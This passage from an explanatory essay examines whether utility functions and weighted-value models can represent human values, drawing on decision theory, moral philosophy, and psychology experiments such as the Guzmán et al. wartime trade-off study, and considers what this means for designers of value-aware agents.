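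reproduces the lexical ordering exactly, because the two lower values together can never contribute more than 120. It gives the bicycle 1,236, the bus 910 and the car 229. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the proof doesn't prevent anyone from building a lexical agent with a utility function. However, the weights now depend on the measuring scale. If the designer switches to hundredths, they have to rise to 10,201, 101 and 1, although the commuter's priorities are the same as before.

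Shi and colleagues establish exactly which lexical orderings have a utility function. At most one value may have more levels than a list can hold, and it must be the least important one. This leaves room for some fairly strict moral views. Someone who wants above all to break as few promises as possible, and only then to keep the cost down, has the utility function

$$u = -(\text{promises broken}) + \frac{1}{1 + \text{cost}}$$

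The second term is never more than 1 and never falls to 0, so no saving can make up for a broken promise.

Conversely, the economist Michael Mandler shows that any preference ordering can be written as a lexical list of yes-or-no criteria. In the commute example, the weighted totals were 0.66 for the bus, 0.64 for the bicycle and 0.50 for the car. Checking first whether an option scores above 0.65, and then whether it scores above 0.60, produces the same ranking. Fitting a checklist to someone's choices therefore reveals no more about how they decide than fitting a weighted sum does.

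### Options that resist comparison

Some philosophers doubt that people's preferences are complete, or that they ought to be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) present Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument and gives it a general form:

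1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

No single utility function can satisfy all three premises. If neither A nor B scores higher, their scores are equal, so anything that scores higher than A must also score higher than B.

Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil, who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying with his mother, may be a moral case of this kind. A slightly safer crossing would have improved the option of joining, but it would hardly have settled his choice.

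Critics give several other explanations. The pupil might be able to rank the options if he knew more about them. John Broome argues instead that such cases are vague. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate which option is better. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) holds that the options are comparable after all, through a fourth relation, being "on a par". One could also insist that A and B are equally good and give up transitivity. If the pupil just doesn't know enough, he may still have a utility function that nobody has discovered. The last two proposals rule out a utility function.

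A designer can represent this kind of incompleteness with a set of utility functions and treat one option as better only if every function in the set ranks it higher. For the driver choosing between the highway and the city route, the designer could fix the weight on sustainability at 1 and let the weight on efficiency range from 2 to 3. The highway scores 0.2 higher at a weight of 2, and the city route scores 0.1 higher at a weight of 3, so neither is better. If the highway's efficiency score improves from −2.10 to −2.08, the new highway is better than the old one at every weight, but it still scores 0.04 lower than the city route at a weight of 3. Replacing one weight with a range is therefore enough for the agent to pass the small-improvement test.

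The agent still has to choose a route. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability": people may have to choose before they have finished judging. His version of maximization lets them take any option that is not worse than another, so either route would do. But a careless agent that applied the rule repeatedly could leave a person worse off, even though each step was permissible. It might swap the musical career for a slightly worse legal one, and then swap that for a slightly worse musical one. Broome answers that a person who has chosen law over music has also chosen it over any worse musical career, and should stick to that choice unless they repudiate it. An agent could do the same if it kept a record of past choices.

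Behaviour may not reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or finds them incomparable. A random utility model treats someone who picks each of two careers half the time as indifferent between them, and it predicts that a small improvement to one will shift the odds only slightly. A person who finds the careers incomparable could behave in much the same way, which is one reason indecision in interviews is hard to interpret. An agent could reasonably settle a tie by tossing a coin, but if the options are incomparable, the person may well want to choose for themselves.

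### Choices that depend on the menu

A utility function gives an option the same score whatever else is available. Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest whose choices don't fit this rule. She politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The first choice requires *u*(nothing) > *u*(apple), and the second requires the reverse.

This looks inconsistent only to someone who doesn't know about manners. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

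A menu can also give the chooser information. In an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs, which may suggest a skilled cook. The customer's beliefs about the steak can change while their values stay fixed, and standard decision theory handles this by keeping beliefs and utilities separate. A guest who would take one of two apples but not the last one has learned nothing new about the apples, but taking the last one is a different kind of act.

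Defenders of utility functions reply that the designer has described the options in too little detail. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another remains" should count as separate options, and then one function fits both choices. This works, but only if the designer already knows which rule the guest is following. An agent that lacked the feature "last one" would see her leave the apple and might conclude that she doesn't like apples. And if designers add a feature every time a prediction fails, the model can fit any choices at all.

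Sen adds in the later paper that preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. The guest might happily eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate. A helpful agent that chose the apple for her would have to decide whether to treat that choice as the host's or as her own.

### Making up for it later

Tzeng and Dignum give an example of a similar problem over time, in which a person drives in a storm on Tuesday and then gives up a drive to a museum on Saturday. The options and weather that Saturday are the same whether or not there was a storm on Tuesday, but the person chooses differently.

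The designer can represent this by scoring the whole month. Suppose driving in the storm is worth 3 to this person and driving to the museum is worth 2. The first car trip in a month carries no penalty, and the second carries a penalty of 4.

| Trips by car | Benefit | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Storm only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Museum only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 1 |

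The best month under the utility function includes the storm trip but not the museum trip. Without a storm, the best month under the same function includes driving to the museum. If each trip were scored separately, both would be included, since each looks worthwhile by itself.

Learning such a function from scratch would be impractical, because thirty yes-or-no decisions have more than a billion possible histories. A designer who guesses the structure has far fewer cases to handle, since the function above needs only a count of car trips so far, which has 31 possible values. But the guess could easily be wrong. If this person sometimes made up for a drive by eating less meat, a count of car trips would leave that out.

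Tzeng and Dignum ask for utility functions with a temporal dimension and suggest research on "temporal trade-offs and compensatory behaviors". But a better formula won't remove a practical difficulty in their example, which is that nobody can observe the compensation yet on the day of the storm. A person who says they will make up for the drive may mean it or may be making an excuse, and the agent has to decide how much to believe them.

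Compensation also suits some values better than others. In another of Tzeng and Dignum's examples, an employee values transparency, but their manager tells them to withhold information from a client during negotiations. Telling that client everything a month later might repair some of the damage, but being unusually frank with a different client would not. Skipping one car trip, by contrast, can offset taking another fairly well. A designer would need to specify which acts can make up for which.

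### Rewriting moral views as maximization

A utility function that scores whole histories can represent almost anything. If it assigns 1 to the history a person actually follows and 0 to every other history, that person maximizes it perfectly. Moral philosophers have debated a more careful version of this construction, called *consequentializing*.

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Many moral views seem incompatible with it, such as the view that people must keep their promises even when breaking them would do a little more good. To consequentialize such a view, philosophers look for a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, they start by counting the act itself as part of its outcome, so that an outcome that includes a broken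 promise ranks lower.

This isn't enough for someone like Abe, who thinks it would be wrong to break his own promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, even though two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentializers such as Douglas Portmore reply that each person may have their own ranking of outcomes. On their view, Abe has a special responsibility for his own actions, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise.

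Jamie Dreier draws the more radical conclusion that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, and that the two differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that there are limits. He defines consequentialism as maximizing exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and shows that a moral theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

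- **Agent neutrality:** if two people face the same possible outcomes, the same choices are right for both of them.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one available option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one situation, then *y* is never right in any situation where *x* is available.

Abe violates the first condition. Brown rejects the reply that each person has their own ranking, because there would then be no single good for everyone to maximize. Howard disagrees, arguing in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* that restrictions like Abe's are compatible with a value that is the same for everyone. A designer who builds an agent for Abe alone doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the agent only has to represent his ranking, but the problem returns if one function has to serve Abe, Bert and Carl.

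The view that every option in a tragic situation is wrong violates the second condition. Dreier considers such views implausible. Martin Peterson would represent them with a circular ranking, in which every option ranks below another, but no utility function can represent such a ranking. An agent that picks the option with the highest score will always recommend something. If the person would want to hear that all the options are wrong, the designer has to add a minimum score for an acceptable act.

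The third condition excludes people who settle for "good enough". Brown's example is a rule that permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the best available total well-being. If the options offer 120, 100 and 80, the rule permits the first two and forbids the third. If they offer 100, 80 and 60, it permits 100 and 80. No single ranking can reproduce these verdicts, because it would have to put 100 above 80 in the first situation and level with it in the second. The rule is still easy to program, because the agent can compute the same well-being scores and accept any option that meets the threshold instead of maximizing.

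Absolute prohibitions are hard to represent in a utility function when outcomes are uncertain. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes how a consequentializer could represent a ban on lying by having each person assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Any act with a nonzero chance of involving a lie then has an expected utility of minus infinity. An agent that speaks on someone's behalf can rarely reduce that chance to zero, so it would have to treat a careful answer and a reckless one as equally bad. A large finite penalty avoids this problem, but it allows a big enough benefit to justify a lie.

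Even where consequentializing succeeds, it provides less than a designer needs. Brown avoids assuming that the goodness of a whole is the sum of the goodness of its parts, so his ranking need not take the form of weights and scores. The general recipe also requires knowing the verdicts first, because it ranks the outcomes of permissible acts above those of impermissible ones. A ranking built this way fits every judgement used to make it but predicts no others, whereas a linear model with three weights makes predictions about new cases that can turn out to be wrong.

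The most serious complaint is that the ranking gives the wrong reasons. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad at all, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise, so their badness can't explain why breaking a promise is wrong. Portmore and others reply that people's reasons for acting come from their reasons to prefer certain outcomes. The verdicts alone can't settle this, because other theories can also be recast without changing their verdicts. For example, one could "Kantianize" utilitarianism by declaring that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure, though Kant would have rejected that account of respect.

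Some philosophers accept this and rewrite theories for purely practical reasons. Seth Lazar does so to apply decision theory to duties under uncertainty, without believing that the resulting formula explains those duties. His position is close to the as-if reading that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopt. The practice is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the formula for the explanation. Schroeder warns that the failure of the arguments for consequentializing affects economics and decision theory, which often represent other moral views in consequentialist form.

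### Valuing one thing because of another

Reasons matter for prediction as well. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that a utility function can record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she values the first *because of* the second. An agent that watched her get the injection might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself.

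In the model that de Font-Reaulx proposes, the value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. If she believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 30 to 10 per cent, it raises her expected value from −3 to −1, so it is worth 2 to her even if she attaches no intrinsic value to it. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing to her, but an agent that had stored only the value 2 for vaccination would still book the appointment.

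The same structure lets an agent predict preferences that it has never observed. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even without a record of how the cousin behaves towards scorpions, because nearly everyone values their health and knows what a scorpion can do to it. In *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019), the researcher Kaj Sotala similarly objects that utility functions describe behaviour but not its causes. A driver who always takes the longer route to save money will stop doing so when driving to hospital with a heart attack, but an agent couldn't predict that from a record of past trips.

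This objection is strongest against designs that attach a score directly to "vaccinated" or "cheap route". Standard expected utility theory can answer part of it by scoring complete outcomes and representing beliefs separately. If Miriam is indifferent to whether she has had the vaccine, both when she is healthy and when she has the flu, her utilities show that the vaccine matters to her only because it affects whether she gets the flu. De Font-Reaulx accepts that existing tools, including some versions of decision theory and reinforcement learning, can represent such relations. The agent needs to model both what Miriam believes and what she wants, but a single score for each option combines the two.

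In the same paper, de Font-Reaulx cites research in cognitive neuroscience as overwhelming support for the claim that people compute expected values over a basic currency of subjective value. That would favor a version of the process reading, though the paper reviews this research only briefly and reports no new experiment. Even if people do compute expected values this way, the calculation might not involve anything like fairness or care for nature, and people might not be aware of it.

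## Whether people consult their values when they act

If people act on their values, those who care most about tradition should most often do traditional things, such as keeping religious holidays. Psychologists test predictions like this by asking people how important each value is to them and how often they do things that express it. They usually report the correlation between the two ratings, which is 0 when the ratings have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line.

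The strength of the link depends on the value, as Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found in three studies:

| Link with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

They suggest that social pressure may explain the difference. Most people help their friends partly because others expect it, so helping reveals little about how highly someone ranks benevolence. Nobody has to go skydiving, so those who do probably value stimulation. This is a problem for designers of value-aware agents, because an assistant in a care home would deal mostly with benevolence and security, which are both among the values most weakly linked to behavior.

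Links between values and behaviour are usually weak to moderate, according to Lee, Bardi and colleagues in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* By a common convention, a correlation of 0.1 is weak, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong. Of two people picked at random, the one who cares more about a value will also do more to express it about 53 per cent of the time if the correlation is weak, 60 per cent if it is moderate and 67 per cent if it is strong, assuming both ratings follow bell curves. A value-aware agent can predict behaviour better than this, because it considers several values at once and can learn their weights from choices. But a designer who just used questionnaire ratings as weights would make many mistakes. Lee and colleagues argue that the link is stronger among people who rate a value highly, although research in four countries found no such difference.

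The correlations are weak but follow a clear pattern. In *Values and behavior: Validating the refined value theory in Russia*, 18 of 19 values correlated more with the behaviour researchers had chosen in advance to express them than with any other behaviour. All 19 correlated negatively with behaviours that express opposing values. This pattern would be hard to explain if values had nothing to do with behaviour. However, *New Approaches in Exploring Value-Behavior Relations* points out that most of this research relies on people's own reports of what they do. Someone who likes to think of themselves as adventurous may exaggerate both how much they value adventure and how adventurously they act. Such exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, since *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that the link also appears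 when peers report the behaviour.

None of this shows what happens during a decision. A regular churchgoer who values tradition might consider that value every Sunday, or might have decided once, twenty years ago, and gone ever since. DevelopmentAid's *From Behavior to Values*, a summary of a European research project, mentions studies that followed young people over time and suggest that changes in behaviour may also lead to changes in values. The churchgoer may have come to value tradition by going to church. Sagiv and Roccas (2021), in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?*, acknowledge that researchers know relatively little about the processes involved.

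### Values without reasons at hand

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are truisms, beliefs that people widely share and rarely question. If so, people should have few reasons ready to support them. In the first experiment, participants analysed their reasons for particular values, and their ratings of those values changed. If someone already had good reasons for valuing equality, listing them should have confirmed the original rating. In the second experiment, the ratings didn't change when the researchers supplied supporting arguments.

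This evidence counts mainly against value-based deliberation. According to Frost's *The Use of Social Values* (2006), Maio and Olson think that values get their importance from strong feelings and from memories of acting on them. A person could therefore weigh fairness against loyalty by how strongly they feel about each, without being able to defend either, and this would still fit the process reading.

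The third experiment gives designers reason to be cautious about asking users to reflect before rating their values. After analysing their reasons, high self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to suit the company they are in, gave ratings that predicted their related attitudes less well than their original ratings did. This did not happen among other participants.

Thinking about reasons can also change behaviour. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, asked some participants for their reasons regarding equality and only reminded others of the value. Everyone then divided points between their own team and another, with substantial incentives to favour their own. Those who had thought about reasons divided the points more equally. In a second experiment, thinking about reasons for helpfulness made people more helpful than rating their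 positive feelings about it did. Reasons also protect a value from criticism. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that a message attacking equality was less persuasive to people who had already worked out a defence of it. If most people already had such reasons in mind, a few minutes' thought about them would probably make less difference.

### Bringing a value to mind

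Oyserman (2015) writes in *Values psychological perspectives* that a value is unlikely to influence behaviour if it doesn't come to mind. Verplanken and Holland (2002) tested this idea in six studies, reported in *Motivated decision-making*. When asked to choose a television, participants who had just been thinking about environmental values gave more attention and weight to environmental information and were more likely to choose the greener model, but only if they considered those values central to who they were. In another study, encouraging people to focus on themselves led them to donate in line with altruistic values, again only if those values were central.

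Verplanken and Holland also found that people chose in line with a value after acting against it in an unrelated context. This gives some support to Tzeng and Dignum's example of the driver who gives up a museum trip to make up for driving in a storm.

A linear utility model can represent reminders if the designer adds a factor for each value:

$$u(x) = \sum_i a_i w_i v_i(x)$$

Here $a_i$ is 0 when value *i* is out of mind and 1 when it is fully in mind. The driver in the earlier example has weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability. With both values in mind, the driver prefers the highway, which scores −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route. On an ordinary morning when sustainability doesn't occur to the driver, the city route scores higher, at −3.6 against −4.2. An agent that observed only ordinary mornings would conclude that this driver cares little about sustainability. Choice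 data can't settle whether the agent should serve the driver as they are on those mornings or as they are after a reminder.

Reminding people of one value can also weaken behaviour that serves the opposite value. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, by Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, people exposed to words about achievement solved more of a puzzle but helped the experimenter less, while words about benevolence had the reverse effect. A model that adds up values with independent weights would predict less help only if helping got in the way of achievement. In similar experiments, words about security made people tidier and less curious.

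These results should be treated with caution because many similar experiments from the 2000s have failed to replicate. More recently, *The Influence of Activating Environmental Values on Recycling Attitudes and Recycling Intentions* (Hendriks, 2020) found no effect among 108 people, who rated photographs of landscapes either before or after answering questions about recycling. But this was not a very good test, because attitudes to recycling averaged 6.2 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. Everyone had also read at the start that the study was about the environment, so the control group may have had the value in mind too.

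Frost describes the best-known case of a reminder failing to change behaviour, John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 experiment. Theology students on their way to give a talk passed someone who seemed ill. Of those who were on time, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were already late. Whether the talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan made no clear difference.

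Psychologists often cite the Good Samaritan experiment as a case of people ignoring their values, but a utility model with fixed weights fits the results rather well. Being late gives people a reason to keep walking, and the topic of the talk doesn't change what stopping or walking on would achieve. Some late students may also have felt obliged to hurry for the sake of the people waiting for them. Others may hardly have noticed the sick man, and so had nothing to weigh. With only 40 students, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the topic.

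### What an action means to the person

People can apply a value to an action only if they have a belief about how the action affects that value. Ponizovskiy and colleagues give the example of someone who cares about nature and believes electric cars harm it. That person's concern for nature should make them dislike electric cars.

They tested this in an experiment with 1,724 people, mostly in the United States, after registering their hypotheses. Participants rated their values and then considered three imaginary choices, reading one of three versions of each, picked at random. In one choice, an immigrant applying for an IT job had faced discrimination from employers, accusations of sexual harassment from a former employee, or neither. The table shows how much participants' attitude to an option, on a seven-point scale, changed with each extra point of importance they gave the value.

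| Value and option | Seems to serve the value | Neutral | Seems to harm the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice: hiring the applicant | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.32 |
| Personal security: sharing a ride with a stranger | +0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Respect for rules: taking a training course | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.08 |

People who cared more about justice were more inclined to hire the applicant in one version and less inclined in another. The neutral ride shows that people also fill in missing information. Those who valued security had not been told it was unsafe, but they disliked it almost exactly as much as when the reviews suggested that the driver had come from a party.

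A value-aware agent therefore needs to know what the person believes about each option. If it relied only on its own measurements of safety or fairness, it could correctly estimate how much weight the person gives a value and still predict the opposite choice. Even this information explains only part of what people say they will do, since the combination of a person's value and the version they read accounted for 1 to 6 per cent of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The participants were also judging unfamiliar situations on a screen, with no routine to follow and plenty of information about the value in question.

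What people have recently thought about can also affect how they apply a value. In two of the four experiments in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), participants considered workplace discrimination against either women or left-handed people, then divided points between two teams in what they believed was a separate study. Those who had considered discrimination against women, the more typical example, divided the points more equally, even though a separate group of students had judged both kinds of discrimination highly unacceptable.

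The typical example changed people's choices without making equality more important to them. This is a problem for a model with fixed weights and fixed scores, which would predict the same choice whenever the options and values are the same. The difference depended systematically on what people had been thinking about a few minutes earlier, so it was not just noise.

### Habits that values may have formed

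A habit is a learned link between a situation and an action, so the situation prompts the action without a new decision. Someone who chose to cycle for environmental reasons ten years ago may now get on the bike because it is eight o'clock. Tzeng and Dignum describe this indirect influence through routines.

This account explains a lot of the evidence so far. Values would correlate with behaviour because they helped form the routines, but only modestly, because convenience and other people helped form them too. A reminder could change what someone does by interrupting the routine. But the account is hard to test, because a habit and a fresh decision look alike until something changes, as with Ben and Ana on the highway.

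Researchers have tried to separate the two by rushing people. The psychologist David Rand and colleagues propose that people develop a general tendency to be generous because cooperation usually benefits them in everyday life. On this account, people in an anonymous experiment have to stop and think before they notice that they could keep the money. If this is right, people in a hurry should give more.

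In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues tested the prediction with over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Participants made four decisions about whether to keep money or give it to charity. In one experiment, some decided under time pressure and others after a delay. In a second, some had to perform a mental task while deciding. Neither time pressure nor the extra task affected how much people gave or how they judged four life-and-death dilemmas.

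The result is evidence against the idea that people are generous by habit and override that habit when they reflect. It is weaker evidence about habits in commuting or shopping, because few people have a routine for dividing money in a laboratory. It also doesn't show that people weighed their values. They might have weighed them quickly in both conditions, or followed the same gut reaction in both and used any extra time to justify it.

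### Values as justifications

Some psychologists think people often decide for reasons other than their values and mention values afterwards. Kristiansen and Zanna (1994) argue in *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* that an attitude, once formed, can bias which values a person considers relevant. Frost describes earlier research by Kristiansen and Zanna in which opponents of abortion thought true friendship more relevant to the issue than supporters did, while supporters put more emphasis on freedom, happiness and a comfortable life. These differences remained after accounting for how important the two sides considered each value in general.

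This pattern is suggestive, but people honestly weighing their values could also produce it. A person who sees abortion as a matter of freedom may support it *because* they see it that way. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know whether the framing or the support came first.

Jonathan Haidt's *social intuitionist model* applies a similar idea to moral judgement in general. As Tinghög and colleagues summarise it, automatic emotional responses drive most moral judgements, and people usually reason afterwards to rationalise them. The main evidence is *moral dumbfounding*, in which people stick to a moral judgement but can't explain it. In the most famous example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people say this is wrong because of the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer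 points out that the story rules these out, they often admit they have no reason but still say it is wrong.

Critics such as the psychologist Edward Royzman reply that many of these people do have reasons. Some may doubt that the siblings could be sure of avoiding harm, just as someone can condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. Others may think that incest is wrong in itself, which counts as a reason even if the interviewer asks for another. Dumbfounding may therefore show that people are bad at defending their principles to a sceptical interviewer, which is roughly what the truisms hypothesis predicts. Even someone with no reason for condemning incest may weigh cost against comfort when choosing a care home.

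Frost's experiments suggest that people sometimes decide by values and sometimes don't. In one, participants' decisions depended on whether an option promoted or threatened a value. In another, which put less emphasis on reasoning, consequences unrelated to the value, such as who would bear the costs, affected decisions. In a third, these consequences mattered less when participants had to explain their decisions and reasoned from principles. Asking people to explain a decision can therefore change it, so an agent that learned from carefully explained choices might overestimate how much values affect a person's other decisions.

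### When circumstances change

The three accounts make different predictions when something changes. Suppose Dana buys the same fair-trade coffee every week and says she does so because farmers deserve fair pay. The table shows what she would probably do next under each account. In the last row, she really buys the coffee for its taste.

| How Dana chooses | The brand loses its fair-trade label | The shop moves the coffee | The recipe changes for the worse |
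|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs her values each time | Switches brand | Looks for it | Keeps buying it, unless it is very bad |
| Buys out of habit | Keeps buying it for now | May pick up another brand | Keeps buying it for now |
| Cites values afterwards | Keeps buying it and finds another reason | Looks for it | Switches brand |

An agent that copied Dana's purchases would keep ordering the coffee after it lost its label, while one that weighed fair pay would switch. If Dana had formed the habit because she valued fair pay, she would probably be grateful that the agent detected a change she might have missed for months. If she only ever liked the taste, she would get worse coffee because of a value that never affected her shopping.

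Moving house could provide a more realistic test because it disrupts many routines at once. If people consult their values mainly when they set up a new routine, environmental values should predict their choice of commute more accurately just after a move than several years later. If people weigh their values every morning, the predictions should be about equally accurate at both times.

The test would be hard to interpret if moving house also changed people's values. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* reports that earlier research has linked major life events to changes in values, so an agent would need to check whether someone's values are still the same after a move or a new job.

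When the coffee loses its label, the agent could check by telling Dana and letting her decide. But the question would bring fair pay to mind, and if Verplanken and Holland are right, she might then choose a brand she would have walked past in the shop.

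## Experiments on trade-offs between moral values

According to Schwartz, people become aware of their values when an action serves one of them and harms another. If people ever weigh their values, they should do it then, so moral dilemmas are a good test of the process reading. But most dilemmas in experiments allow only two answers, such as pushing someone off a bridge or not, and either answer could come from weighing the two sides or from just following a rule. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* by adding options in between.

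### A war with more than two answers

In the dilemma, country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only the opposing army, 6 million soldiers will die, about half on each side, but almost no civilians will. If A bombs B's cities until 4 million civilians are dead, B will surrender and almost no soldiers will die. A can also combine the two strategies, in which case each civilian killed saves about 1.5 soldiers. Bombing as much as possible minimizes total deaths, but respecting the rule against killing bystanders means not bombing at all.

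Guzmán and colleagues presented 21 versions of this dilemma to 1,745 adults in the United States. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and the number saved per civilian killed ranged from about 1.2 to 7. Fifteen versions offered at least one compromise, and six offered only the two extremes. Each participant answered all 21 versions twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

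Seventy-one per cent of participants chose at least one compromise. Accidental clicks can't explain this, because 85 per cent of those who compromised under a given framing did so three or more times. Most participants also considered who had been willing to take part in the war. Across the two rounds, 69 per cent never treated a willing group better than the same group when it was unwilling.

### Testing choices for consistency

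Someone who maximizes a utility function should choose consistently as the options change. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) defines this consistency precisely. A person who chooses *x* when *y* is available reveals that they consider *x* at least as good as *y*. Their choices violate GARP if they reveal this, directly or through a chain of comparisons, but elsewhere reveal that the person considers *y* better than *x*.

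Two choices are enough to violate it. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the millions of civilians spared and the millions of soldiers saved.

| Lives at risk | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million soldiers, 4 million civilians | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| 7 million soldiers, 2 million civilians | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |

1. In the first version, this person chooses (0, 6) over (1, 4). But (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), because it saves another million soldiers at no cost. So (0, 6) must be better than (1, 3).
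2. In the second version, they choose (1, 3) over (0, 7). But (0, 7) is better than (0, 6) for the same reason. So (1, 3) must be better than (0, 6).

No utility function that treats every extra life saved as an improvement can represent both choices. The choices are also morally odd, because this person is less willing to bomb in the second version, even though bombing there saves more soldiers per civilian killed.

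Such contradictions can involve long chains of choices, and one person could commit up to 152 of them across the 21 versions. The test assumes that people's preferences stay the same within a round, so anyone who changed their mind during one could look inconsistent. Even so, between 71 and 78 per cent of participants never violated GARP, depending on the framing. The next table compares them with simulated participants, for the framing in which neither group was willing.

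| Participants | No violations | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All real participants | 71% | 0 |
| Real participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: fully consistent apart from one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Simulated: respond to incentives, otherwise random | about 0% | 45 |
| Simulated: choose at random | about 0% | 61 |

Guzmán and colleagues simulated participants who merely responded to incentives by drawing each of a participant's answers from a different, randomly chosen person. As a group, the simulated participants saved more soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, just as the real participants did. But each one's answers didn't come from a single set of preferences, so they constantly contradicted one another.

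The figure for all real participants is slightly inflated, because someone who always picks the same extreme can't violate GARP, and 367 people did this in both rounds. The people who compromised provide a better test, and most of them were also perfectly consistent.

### The function behind the average answer

Guzmán and colleagues call their utility function a *rightness function*, to avoid confusion with utilitarian morality. The one they fitted to the average answers is

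$$v(c, s) = \alpha^{1/\sigma} c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved. The weight on civilians is α, and σ controls how strongly the answer responds to the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed. The fitted σ is close to 2, so the function is roughly a sum of square roots:

$$v(c, s) \approx \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$$

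The function favours compromises because its square roots make the first million civilians spared add more rightness than the fourth million. A linear function favours an extreme unless the two extremes tie. With weights of 0.61 on civilians and 0.39 on soldiers, it would spare every civilian if each civilian death saved fewer than 1.56 soldiers, and none if each saved more. Some participants switched between the extremes in roughly this way, so a linear model might suit them, but it would be a poor fit for those who compromised.

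In the opening case, sparing *c* million civilians leaves *s* = 6 − 1.5*c* million soldiers saved. At the best point, sparing one more civilian adds exactly as much rightness as losing 1.5 soldiers takes away, which gives

$$\frac{s}{c} = 1.5^{\sigma} \times \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

When neither group is willing, α is 0.61 and σ is 1.99, so the ratio is about 1.43. Solving 1.43*c* = 6 − 1.5*c* then gives about 2.0 million civilians spared. The same calculation for each framing gives:

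| Framing | α | σ | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.98 | 1.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 1.99 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

The function fits the data almost perfectly, but the data are 63 averages, one for each version under each framing. If half the participants spared every civilian and the other half spared none, the average would look like a compromise that nobody had chosen. The close fit therefore doesn't show how well the function would predict any one person's choices.

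### Weights that depend on the situation

Changing only who supported the war or volunteered to fight raises the weight on civilians from 0.49 to 0.80. An agent that learned the weights when neither group was willing and applied them to a war between volunteers would spare 2.0 million civilians, while the average participant would spare 2.9 million.

The difference appeared within individuals as well as in the averages, since 78 per cent of participants answered differently in their two rounds. Of these, 49 per cent had no GARP violations in either round, so they apparently applied one consistent set of priorities in the first round and a different one in the second. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a rightness function for the situation at hand and then discards it.

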